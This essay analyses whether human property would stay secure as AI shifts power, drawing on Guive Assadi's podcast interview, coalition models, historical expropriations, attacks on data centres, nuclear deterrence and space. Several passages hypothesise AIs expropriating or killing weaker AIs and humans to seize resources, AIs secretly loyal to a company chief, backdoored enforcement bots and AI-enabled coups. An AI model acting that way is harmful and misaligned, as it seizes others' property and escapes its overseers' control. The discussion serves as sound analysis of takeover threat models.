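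Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years.

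Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't account for all of the losses. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) filled the gap in Russia's national accounts for 1913 to 1928 and found that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than historians had thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war. An earlier working paper, *Russia's Real National Income*, describes the civil war years as also the period of War Communism. The revision helps Assadi's argument because it moves losses into the years when the government was confiscating property, but it doesn't separate the effects of the policy from those of the fighting.

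A bigger problem with using Russia to explain Alaska is that the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner at once. Their failure is good evidence that taking from everyone ruins an economy, but much weaker evidence about the effects of taking from a few people and leaving the rest alone.

Assadi also argues that respect for property is not an instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically made good hunters share their kills, and ridiculed, shunned or even murdered those who refused. He finds this reassuring because it means AIs could respect property without human instincts. But if people adopted property rules because they benefited from them, they might also drop the rules when they no longer benefit.

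### When the strong party is a human owner

Assadi accepts that his argument works only if the strong would lose by switching to a different rule, and he considers three alternatives.

If only a single supreme AI has property, it has no reason to worry about setting a bad example, because nobody else matters to it. Assadi concedes that his argument fails in this case but thinks the case is unlikely. In January 2026 he gave a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips. That estimate now looks rather low, since AI has taken on a growing share of AI research during the year. The same problem arises if a human owner gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overcome everyone else combined. His AI's obedience to him would not protect his neighbours.

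Another possible rule protects only those who are extremely good at coordinating. AIs that could make perfectly reliable deals might rob everyone else and still trust one another afterwards. The equivalent among human owners would be a club of rich people whose AIs negotiate and monitor their agreements. Assadi doubts that deals will ever be perfectly reliable, because parties hide their abilities and cannot bind their future selves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

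The last alternative is that only AIs have property. Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war, and that AIs might just as well form coalitions with humans. If every AI obeys an owner, the AIs own nothing, so owners cannot split into AIs and humans. But they could divide in other ways, for example by agreeing to respect only fortunes above a certain size, only the property of citizens of certain countries, or only land in productive use.

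A stronger party may respect property for fear of being the next to lose it, and this reasoning applies well to human owners of AI. Assadi expects AIs to worry that better AIs will make them obsolete, and an owner could similarly worry that a rival's AI will overtake their own. Owners also already live under the same laws as their poorer neighbours and hold shares in many of the same companies.

Another deterrent Assadi suggests in the interview is that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, weaker AIs might stage a kind of general strike, or at least demand higher wages. Obedient AIs would do neither, so only other owners could punish a robber, for example by refusing to sell him chips or electricity. The protection therefore depends on how many independent owners there are.

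### Three owners who need one another

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this fear. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members'. Any group with more than half of the total can permanently expel everyone else, and those who remain may then expel more people in the same way. When the expulsions stop, the survivors divide a fixed pie in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise about their later actions.

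A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. Suppose three owners have strengths of 3, 4 and 5.

1. Any two of them are stronger than the third, so any two could expel the third.
2. But a pair would not last. Its stronger member would have more than half of the pair's power and would expel the other.
3. The weaker member of any proposed pair can see this coming and refuses to join.
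4. Nobody has more than half of the total of 12, so nobody can act alone.

All three therefore stay, with 25%, 33% and 42% of the pie. In another example, the paper adds a fourth person with a strength of 10. He is stronger than any two of the others combined, so none of them dares to join him against another. But the three have a combined strength of 12 and can trust one another once he has gone, so they expel him and he loses everything, while even the weakest of them is safe.

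If the owner with a strength of 5 had 8 instead, he could expel the other two even if they allied, because they have only 7 between them. Nobody would then be left to expel him. He could gain this advantage quickly. Suppose strength grows in line with wealth, at 30% a year for the owner who starts with 5 and at 5% for the others. After one year he has 6.5 against their 7.35, but after two years he has 8.45 against their 7.7.

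Making expulsion harder can hurt the weakest owner. Suppose three owners have power 3, 4 and 5, and a group needs more than 60% of the total power to expel the rest. The owners with 4 and 5 have 75% of the total, so they can expel the owner with 3. The stronger of the two then has only 56% of their combined power, which is too little to expel the other, so they can trust each other and no longer need the third. If the threshold is 75% or more, nobody can expel anyone. A high threshold is a little like an advantage for defenders in war, so a moderate improvement in defence could lead to a weak owner's expulsion.

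The results also depend on the number of members and the model's assumptions. Under majority rule, adding or removing one member always breaks a self-enforcing coalition. If the members are about equally strong, the coalition can be self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 or 15. Four nearly equal owners are not stable, because three of them can expel the fourth and then trust one another. In James Jordan's pillage model, however, four equal owners are stable, because the loot would add to the robbers' power and upset the balance between them.

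All of this assumes that people look ahead. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin discuss in a later paper, expected a junta to keep expelling members until one man was left. The same would happen to the owners with 3, 4 and 5 if the weaker member of a pair failed to see that he would be next.

The model also concerns membership of the ruling group and ignores original holdings. An owner with a quarter of the power gets a quarter of the resources, even if she started with half the land. Because total resources are fixed, takings do not discourage production. The model therefore supports only one part of Assadi's argument, the fear of being next.

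### Taking from a few and stopping there

The strong may be able to rob one group without endangering themselves. In the coalition paper's example, four owners have strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three strongest expel the weakest and then stop, because each of them is weaker than the other two combined. All three gain, and the share of the owner with 4, for instance, rises from 17% to 19%. The owner with 2 has no protection because the others do not need her to keep one another in check.

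Filan raises a similar worry in the interview. Property rights encourage useful work, so it makes sense to protect the property of those who do it. But if humans do nothing useful, AIs could take their property and leave every productive AI alone. Assadi replies that productive AIs will eventually become obsolete too, so a rule that takes property from those who do nothing useful would eventually harm them as well.

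Participants in one forum debate compared humans who own property alongside stronger AIs to pensioners, whose wealth young people could vote to seize. One critic thought young people refrain because they want to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organize. He expected only the difficulty of organizing to restrain AIs, and not for long.

Human owners are different. A growth-maximising owner whose AI does everything does no work himself, so a rule against people who do no work would also apply to him. He would be safer with a rule about how owners use their assets, such as one that lets people take "idle" land. A human-centred owner with a forest or a large garden would have reason to worry about such a rule.

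Assadi draws on Martin Niemöller to warn that takings spread. Niemöller was a German pastor who supported Hitler at first and turned against him when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. But exclusion can also stay limited to certain groups for a very long time. American slaveholders had secure title to their farms for generations while the people they enslaved could own almost nothing. Under coverture, English and American law gave husbands control of much of their wives' property without making the husbands' own property less secure.

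### Selective protection in Mexico

In *The Politics of Property Rights*, Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) argue that political violence does not always stop economic growth, because a government can provide secure property as a private good to selected owners. They study Mexico under the dictatorship of Porfirio Díaz, from 1876 to 1911, and during the coups, revolutions and civil wars that followed until 1929. They find that this selective protection can continue even when the government keeps changing.

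The selected owners still needed a reason to trust Díaz, since a ruler strong enough to protect property can also seize it. *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (Wasserman 2005), a review of this book and two related ones, describes how Díaz gave other powerful people a stake in the owners' profits. A banking law of 1897, for example, let each state governor award one bank charter, and the governors inevitably chose their political allies. If Díaz had robbed the banks, he would have made enemies of the governors.

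The bankers did badly when the regime fell. During the civil war, the winning side shut two thirds of the banks, took the gold and silver reserves of several others and printed large amounts of worthless money. But the new rulers needed loans too, so in the 1920s Presidents Obregón and Calles let bankers write their own rules again. Politicians borrowed heavily from the new national bank, and some of the old bankers returned. Domestic banking grew rapidly, even though the government left its foreign creditors unpaid.

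The Mexican case is a problem for Assadi's argument. Mexican bankers had seen the government rob banks and could see it defaulting on foreigners, but they went back into business once they had protection of their own. Maurer estimates that banking privileges under Díaz cost Mexico 1.6% of its output every year. Wasserman rightly calls this loss staggering, but Díaz still stayed in power for decades, since he and his allies received much of the benefit while other Mexicans bore most of the cost.

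After the Mexican Revolution, generals protected the large estates in return for a share of the income. That protection depended on the generals' power. By the 1930s, under President Cárdenas, they were much weaker, and the government redistributed land on a large scale.

Wasserman mainly criticises Haber and his co-authors for often stating what politicians or investors wanted without quoting a letter or memorandum as evidence. Their account is therefore more reliable on who kept property than on why they kept it. It suggests that a human owner's security could depend more on whether someone powerful gains from her holdings than on whether the country is orderly.

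### Japanese Americans in 1942

In 1942 the United States treated a small minority in roughly the way Assadi thinks it would not treat Alaskans. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and confined them in camps. About two thirds were American citizens. Many had only a week or so to sell or store what they owned, and buyers took advantage.

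Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War claimed about $148 million under a 1948 compensation law, and the government paid about $37 million. In the 1980s a federal commission estimated that they had lost between $41 million and $206 million in property and between $108 million and $164 million in income, at 1945 prices. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted $20,000 to each internee who was still alive.

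The losses ruined many Japanese American families but barely affected the wider system of property, and nothing like the Russian collapse followed. American output rose during the war, and the courts went on enforcing other people's contracts. Japanese Americans were only about 0.1% of the population, and most other Americans could easily tell that they would not be next. Many of the losses came through hurried sales rather than outright confiscation, so they fell short of the total expropriation that Assadi has in mind.

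In Hawaii, unlike in California, the US government did not intern most people of Japanese ancestry. It interned fewer than 2,000, even though the attack on Pearl Harbor had happened there. They made up more than a third of the population, and the islands' economy depended on their work. The military commander resisted a mass removal partly because he needed their labour. The comparison isn't perfect, because Hawaii was also under martial law, which gave the army other ways to control people. Still, human-centred owners who produce little that their neighbours need would be more like the Japanese Americans of California.

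### If the strong could trust one another

The weakest of the three owners in the coalition model is safe only because the other two cannot make a binding deal. If the owners with strengths of 4 and 5 could commit never to expel each other, they would expel the third and raise their shares from 33% and 42% to 44% and 56%. AI could therefore make weak owners less secure if it makes promises more reliable.

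Filan suggests that AIs might coordinate much better than humans by running accurate simulations of one another. Assadi agrees that this would be valuable, and would like to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would defraud him. But he thinks humans could use some of the same methods, and that AIs would have to worry about later AIs with even better ones.

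He also points out that large differences in sophistication are already common. A man selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a gap alone makes trade or property impossible. The example is less helpful on the question of force, because Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a government much stronger than either.

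Obedient AI may make it harder for strong owners to trust one another. An AI with fixed goals could perhaps reveal them to a partner, but an obedient AI reveals little about what its owner will want in ten years, and it cannot credibly promise to refuse his orders. Two owners who planned to rob a third would each have to worry that the other would later turn on him. They could avoid this by handing control of some of their weapons to an AI that neither could command alone, if both were confident that it had no back door. So the fear of being robbed next may last longer among human owners than among the AIs that Assadi describes, but it is not permanent.

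### An owner who needs nobody else's investment

Another participant in the forum debate stated the conditions for stable property more precisely than Assadi does. Shifts in power must be uncertain, and the parties must either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialization. A critic asked how large these gains and how strong the dislike of risk would need to be, but got no figures.

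Suppose that if a rich owner robs his neighbour, there is a 5% chance that everyone else becomes afraid and stops dealing with him. If 40% of his wealth depends on those dealings, his expected loss is 2% of his wealth. In the earlier example with growth rates of 5% and 30%, the human-centred owner's fortune after 20 years was about 1.4% of the richer owner's, so he would gain less by robbing her than he would expect to lose. If he cares only about his expected wealth, he should leave her alone. But if only 20% of his wealth depends on other people, his expected loss falls to 1%, and he would gain by robbing her.

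On these assumptions, an owner becomes safer as she becomes poorer relative to the stronger party, because her property is worth less compared with what he would risk by taking it. This is probably part of the reason very rich people rarely commit petty theft. Land may be an exception, because if the stronger party wants to maximise growth and needs more sites when no others are available, her land could become more valuable to him as his fortune grows.

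The more serious danger is that the stronger party becomes self-sufficient. According to a story Assadi tells in the interview, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. The farmers survived because the Mongols could not replace them. Someone who owned enough robots could take the land and farm it without the farmers.

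A human owner who seized his rivals' chips could replace his trading partners by running his own AI on those chips to do the work he used to pay others for. Filan imagines a similar case in which the best AIs do 60% of all work and weaker AIs do the other 40%. If the best AIs killed the weaker ones, they could run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap AIs might always be better for simple jobs. Filan thinks valuable computers might become much harder to break, and they agree that this is an open question.

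Even if robbery is a bad idea for almost everyone, a few owners may try it. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Others would then have less reason to respect the rule against taking property, and expropriation might spread. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but hopes the other parties would enforce the rule, as he thinks the United States should have done when settlers invaded Cherokee land. The other parties would have a strong motive to do so, but they could succeed only if together they were stronger than the robber.

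## How AI changes the balance of force around fixed assets

Anyone seizing a province, or even a large estate, has usually needed soldiers to drive the owners off, clerks to rewrite the land register and guards to keep the owners out, and any of these people can refuse. Machines that obey whoever owns them could do all of this work. AI could also let people turn wealth into weapons faster, and it makes some kinds of property much harder to protect than others.

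### Force without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power over a country has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI could replace those people. A head of state might build a robot army personally loyal to him. A small group might have sole access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons or hacking. An army might buy AIs that are secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that sold them. This could happen even if every AI obeys its owner, because the generals may be wrong about who the owner is.

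In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had far more force than the Russian parliament, which was defying them. But commanders of the units that were supposed to storm the parliament building held back, which an army of obedient machines would not have done, and the coup collapsed within three days.

People can't be relied on to refuse, though. Sixty years earlier, the Soviet government had taken the land and livestock of tens of millions of peasants with the help of police, soldiers, village activists and more than 25,000 volunteers from the factories. A government's need for helpers does little to protect a minority that the helpers have learned to despise, as many had learned to despise the richer peasants. If AI replaced the helpers, such a minority would lose less protection than everyone else.

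Machines could also make stolen land cheaper to hold. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research institute RAND, observed in 1995 that controlling a hostile population has often taken about 20 soldiers or police for every thousand inhabitants. At that ratio, a region of a million people would need 20,000. If each costs $100,000 a year, an invader who can extract only $1 billion a year from the region would spend $2 billion and lose money. If a machine could replace each of them for $10,000 a year, the invader would spend $200 million and make a profit of $800 million.

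Defenders can buy the same machines as attackers. A farmer who could never raise a militia could have machine guards that don't sleep or desert, and if everyone had them in proportion to their wealth, the odds in a simple contest over her farm might hardly change. The worst period is probably when a few owners have such machines and everyone else still relies on people. But the police and the army enforce everybody's titles, so if they consist of machines that obey one person, every title in the country depends on that person.

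### Turning a larger economy into a stronger army

The richer side isn't always the stronger one. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about 5%, yet Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42 with steamships and better guns. An owner who becomes richer than his neighbours would still have to turn that wealth into force to take their land.

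The most obvious way AI could shift the balance of force is by helping a country build more weapons. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, drawing on the world's largest car industry. Suppose two countries start with equal arms output, and the first increases its output by 5% a year. If the second has AI-run factories that double their output every year, it will be making ten times as much as the first after about three and a half years. If its output doubles only every five years, this will take about 26 years. Factories need ore, electricity and building sites, so doubling every year may be out of reach for some time, and neighbours would probably notice the construction.

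AI may improve weapons before it increases their number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. It predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

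At that speed, a one-year lead equals ten years at the old pace, roughly the difference between the biplane fighters of 1935 and the jets of 1945. But according to the paper, mathematics and computer science are likely to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An AI might design a new missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test it and build a factory for it. In a paper on international security, OpenAI ranks speeding up scientific discovery among the most important abilities for statecraft, along with planning and with understanding and anticipating events.

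Hacking is probably the fastest way to turn an AI lead into force, because it needs no factory. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, calls AI models the decisive tools in cyberspace for both attack and defence. A company could run thousands of copies of a new model on the day it finishes training. But an intruder's access lasts only until the asset's holder notices and repairs the fault. That access may be enough to empty an account or stop a power station, but it is unlikely to be enough to occupy a farm.

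*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that combines all these routes. In this "dominance doctrine", AI that automates AI research makes any lead grow, and the leader uses it to develop weapons that neutralize every opponent cheaply. Some adherents think a lead of a few months could be decisive, though the evidence for such figures consists of experts' predictions. The paper also describes a rival school that expects AI to automate a great deal of work without letting one party overpower all the others. It adds that a country that won the race might not remain stable internally, which matters to anyone who owns land there.

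### If a company broke the internet's cryptography first

A private firm could reach a dangerous capability before any government does. For example, while a company is testing an unreleased model, the model might find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Cryptography protects property directly. A bank uses it to check that a payment order comes from the account holder, and a grid operator can use it to check that a command comes from the control room. Someone who could forge these messages could move money or switch off a power plant without using soldiers.

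Governments used to make such discoveries first. British intelligence worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it. In the imagined case, the company would know of the weakness first, and the government might learn of it only if the company reported it. A growth-maximising owner might exploit it instead. Rivals with similar models might soon find the same weakness, but the owner could empty accounts before they did.

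### Comparing land, power plants and data centres

The balance of force depends on the parties' weapons and on what they are fighting over. An attacker may want to use the asset or only to deprive its holder of it.

| | Farmland | Power plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder move it? | No | Rarely, except for small generators and panels | The building no, the chips with some effort, the data easily |
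| Can she hide it? | No | No | Hardly, because it is large and uses a great deal of power |
| Can she harden it? | It needs little hardening, but is hard to fence off | Partly, at high cost | Partly, at high cost, and it still needs outside power |
| Can an attacker destroy it? | With difficulty, though he can spoil it for years | Yes, and rebuilding is slow | Yes, but copies of the data may survive elsewhere |
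| Can anyone disable it from afar? | No, though they can disable the machinery | Sometimes | Often, and the holder can too |
| Can a captor use it? | Yes, almost at once | Yes, with fuel, staff and a grid connection | Only if the chips are intact and he can unlock and maintain them |

Land is the most tempting asset to an invader because it survives the fighting, can be used straight away and will still grow wheat in a century. A data centre is less tempting because it is fragile and its chips become obsolete within years. It may also be useless to a thief, particularly if its chips have hardware locks.

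In 2022, Russian soldiers stole about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. They took some of it to Chechnya, more than a thousand kilometres away, but found that someone had locked it remotely. The Russian army kept the fields around Melitopol, which nobody could lock.

Power plants fall in between. Russia also captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Its last working reactor shut down that September. Three years later the plant was still generating no electricity, and each side had denied its use to the other.

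Human-centred owners will probably hold a larger share of their wealth as land and homes, which a conqueror can use, so they have more reason to fear conquest. Growth-maximising owners will hold more of theirs as chips and power plants, which a conqueror is more likely to break, so they have more reason to fear sabotage.

### Attacks on data centres and energy sites

In early March 2026, at the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. A second site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. The data centres had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which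 are meant to stop intruders and cannot stop a missile.

Amazon relied mainly on duplication for protection. It divides each region into at least three zones, each with its own data centres, all within 100 kilometres of one another. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all three failing that year would be one in a million. But failures caused by an enemy's attacks are not independent. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

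Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and the company could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had restored their systems elsewhere from backups.

Amazon could easily afford the loss. It reportedly gave customers about $150 million in credits, which its insurance would not cover, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. That is about eight hours' revenue for its cloud business, which took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The figure excludes damage to buildings and machines, but Amazon was planning to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure. A smaller company whose only data centre was in Bahrain might have lost everything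 in the same strike.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military. They later published a list of 18 other possible targets, including American technology companies and the Emirati firm G42. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened landowners as well as chip owners when he warned governments and investors in the region to give AI companies that help Iran's enemies "No finance, equity, land, and energy".

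Investors have mostly carried on. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad stoppage on more than $100 billion of major projects in the Gulf, despite sharply higher insurance costs. But the Emirates are reconsidering a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus and might spread its data centres across the country, according to six people familiar with the plans cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Dispersal would make it harder to destroy all the data centres at once, but there would be more sites to guard.

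Energy sites have been no safer. In February 2025, a drone tore a hole in the steel shelter over the ruined reactor at Chernobyl. Estimates of the repair cost have reached about €500 million, around ten thousand times the likely price of the drone. That ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because Ukraine shoots down most drones and the attacker has to pay for those too. Germany is at peace, but in January 2026 an arson attack cut off electricity to about 45,000 households in Berlin, some for several days.

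Attacks on energy and computing assets can also provoke each other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, Iranian state media claimed that a later strike had destroyed the Bahrain site in revenge for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. The claim that the site was destroyed comes from one side in a war, so it needs some caution.

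None of these attackers gained any chips or electricity. They wanted to hurt the holder or someone connected with her. The contest models understate this danger because they usually assume that an attacker fights to win the asset.

### When more spending on both sides helps the defender

In the formula used earlier for a contest over a power station, the outcome doesn't change if both sides double their spending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe question this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). (This Garfinkel is not the economist who wrote with Skaperdas.) In their simple models of ground invasions and of hacking, with technology held fixed, increased spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

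On land, increasing both sides' forces in the same proportion can help the defender, who may eventually have enough guards to cover every gap. If an estate has 100 gates and 10 guards, a single raider can enter through any of the 90 unguarded gates. With 100 guards and ten raiders, the ratio is the same, but every gate has a guard.

Hacking works in a similar way. Suppose a program that controls a power plant has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and she does not. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for each flaw.

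1. If both search very little and *p* is 0.1%, he can expect to have 0.1 usable flaws, and his chance of having at least one is about 10%.
2. If both search harder and *p* rises to 50%, he can expect 25 usable flaws and is practically certain to get in.
3. If both search extremely hard and *p* reaches 99.9%, his chance falls back to about 10%. At 99.99%, it is about 1%.

AI makes it much easier to search for flaws, so it could take both sides through this whole sequence. The defender would be worse off in the middle, and would be better off in the long run only if she keeps up with the attacker. If he finds 99.9% of 100 flaws and she finds only half, he has about 50 to choose from.

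A poor owner's security depends on whether she can share other people's defences. A rich company that fixes a software flaw can give the repair to everyone who uses the program without weakening its own protection. But a guard or missile interceptor that is protecting a neighbour's property may be unavailable when she needs it. AI may therefore do more to secure small owners' computers than their land.

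The pattern depends on the defender being able to block the routes of attack. A data centre that must survive every incoming missile may not become safer when both sides buy more missiles and interceptors, particularly if interceptors cost more than missiles.

### Whether AI would undermine nuclear deterrence

So far, a country with nuclear weapons has been able to protect its territory from a much richer one, provided it has a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, argue that AI's effect on this capability matters more than its effect on economies or conventional armies. They think an AI lead cannot bring total dominance as long as nuclear states keep their second-strike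 capability.

The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks AI could make a disarming first strike feasible. AI-assisted research might let a country find submarines and mobile launchers, aim its missiles more precisely and shoot down any missiles fired in return. The technologies are known but too expensive or slow to deploy at the necessary scale, so the argument depends on AI making large structures in space much cheaper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects the advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile.

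A rough calculation shows how effective such a strike would have to be. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one and intercepts 90% of the survivors. Each warhead then has a 0.5% chance of getting through. The chance that none does is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker would more likely than not lose a city. To cut that risk to 1%, the attacker would need to destroy about 99.3% of the warheads and intercept about 99.3% of the rest. The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, which would be false if the attacker failed to find a submarine, because all the warheads on it would survive the strike together.

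Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the better argument as long as the hard part is building the hardware. Thousands of satellites and interceptors take time to make and launch, and rivals can watch and respond by hiding their weapons better or adding more. If AI speeds up manufacturing as much as research, Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument gets weaker. A leader would also have to trust an untested system to protect his own cities.

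Even a perfectly reliable nuclear deterrent protects only some property. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, hit an American company's buildings even though the United States has thousands of warheads. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre. A nuclear deterrent also doesn't protect owners from their own government, or from a neighbour who has taken control of that government.

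### Sabotage as protection against a runaway leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that because data centres are so easy to break, nobody may be able to use them to get too far ahead. They expect that a country whose rival is close to dominating the world through AI will sabotage the rival's projects, starting with covert interference and attacking data centres if necessary. Since every government knows this, they argue, none can expect to win by racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

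This would help weaker owners, who would not have to match the leader's strength as long as somebody could still break the leader's machines. Events in 2026 support the argument in one respect. Iran's economy is far smaller than America's, but a few drones helped put a cloud region out of action for more than six months.

On the other hand, the strikes barely slowed Amazon down. A leading AI company could keep copies of its models on several continents, so a rival would have to hit many sites, perhaps including some inside a nuclear-armed country. The Emirates' plan to spread out their campus is sensible protection against Iran, but if everyone did the same, sabotage would become a less reliable check on whoever leads in AI.

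Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubts that governments can see a rival's progress clearly enough, agree on what would justify an attack, or be sure that an attack would set the rival back for long. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the first problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a real breakthrough, or bomb a data centre because of one that never happened. The problem gets worse if progress comes from better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite photographs the way a building site does.

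Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that governments can make them clearer by talking. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about unclear lines, but it doesn't help much if one side gets ahead before anyone notices. The NonZero Newsletter points out that America's lead over China, which it estimates at seven months, would give China a growing incentive to strike first if AI came close to conferring dominance. Preventive attacks are themselves a danger to property.

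Deterrence by sabotage also works between governments. It gives a government a reason to hold back its own AI projects, but not to protect a farmer from a rich neighbour in the same country. Actual sabotage would also damage other people's property, since a data centre often shares its power supply with the surrounding towns.

### Holdings in space

Nearly all the sunlight and raw material that anyone could own is beyond Earth, so the offence-defence balance in space could matter more than anything else in the long run. In a reply to Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete, one reader gave perhaps an 80% chance that space combat favours defenders in most respects. He concluded that leaving growth-maximising parties completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value.

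The figure is one reader's personal judgement, supported by a short argument. Things in space are far apart, and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever gets to a star first can devote a small part of its resources to defences, and an attacker must then send far more. The reader also raised a serious counterargument. The most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge attacks, which would make them easy targets, and an owner who replaced them with safer ones would lose a lot of efficiency.

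Distance also helps an attacker in one way. Sending one kilogram at a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much as a large power station produces in five days, but the kilogram arrives with all that energy, equal to about 100,000 tons of TNT. As with data centres, the place may therefore be easy to destroy but hard to capture, since an attacker who wants to occupy it has to slow down at the end, bring machinery and fight whoever is there.

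The reader used "defence dominance" to mean that the first to arrive can, with little effort, keep out others who want the same resources. He left out vacuum decay because nobody would gain resources from it. This hypothetical process would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He still put the chance that somebody could trigger it at around 40%, so a holder who wants to keep her star for a billion years has to account for it.

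Carlsmith is surprised by how often people confidently tell him that space warfare favours defence. He says he is no expert on the physics, but nobody has fought a war between stars, and the outcome depends on technologies that don't exist. If they are wrong, he expects it to be harder to agree on arms limits with someone who values power and growth for their own sake. Ordinary rivals can agree to limit their weapons because both would rather spend the money on something else, but this kind of rival may be happy to keep building them.

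Near Earth, the balance may already favour attack. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more manoeuvrable spacecraft and better tracking favour attackers in space today, though the US Space Force could offset this by prioritising defence. Satellites are minutes or hours away from an enemy, while the nearest star is more than four light years away, so attackers could have the advantage near Earth even if defenders have it between stars. The balance would shift from one to the other within the solar system, where most of the first valuable sites will be.

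Defence dominance protects whoever arrives first, so human-centred owners can lose out even if defence wins. The reader's 20% also leaves out this loss. Suppose growth-maximising owners take half of everything before the others start, and their half is worthless by human-centred standards. Human-centred owners then lose that half for good if defence wins (an 80% chance) and lose everything if offence wins (a 20% chance), so their expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 60%.

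Defenders might well start settling space late. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that the institutions most likely to control defensive AI, such as armies, police forces and governments, may lack the mandate or the wish to do so. Even if an AI faithfully guarded its owners' farms and cities, somebody else could then use the resources of the rest of the solar system to build a much larger force.

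## Why a coming shift in power undermines agreements over property

A landowner who expects her neighbour to become stronger than her could ask him, while they are still about equally strong, to sign a treaty promising never to take her land. He might sign sincerely, but if nobody can enforce the treaty, he can reopen it once he is stronger, and both know this when they sign. This is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach or keep an agreement that would be better for both because one will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself. It can give her a reason to attack before he grows stronger, even if neither of them wants a war.

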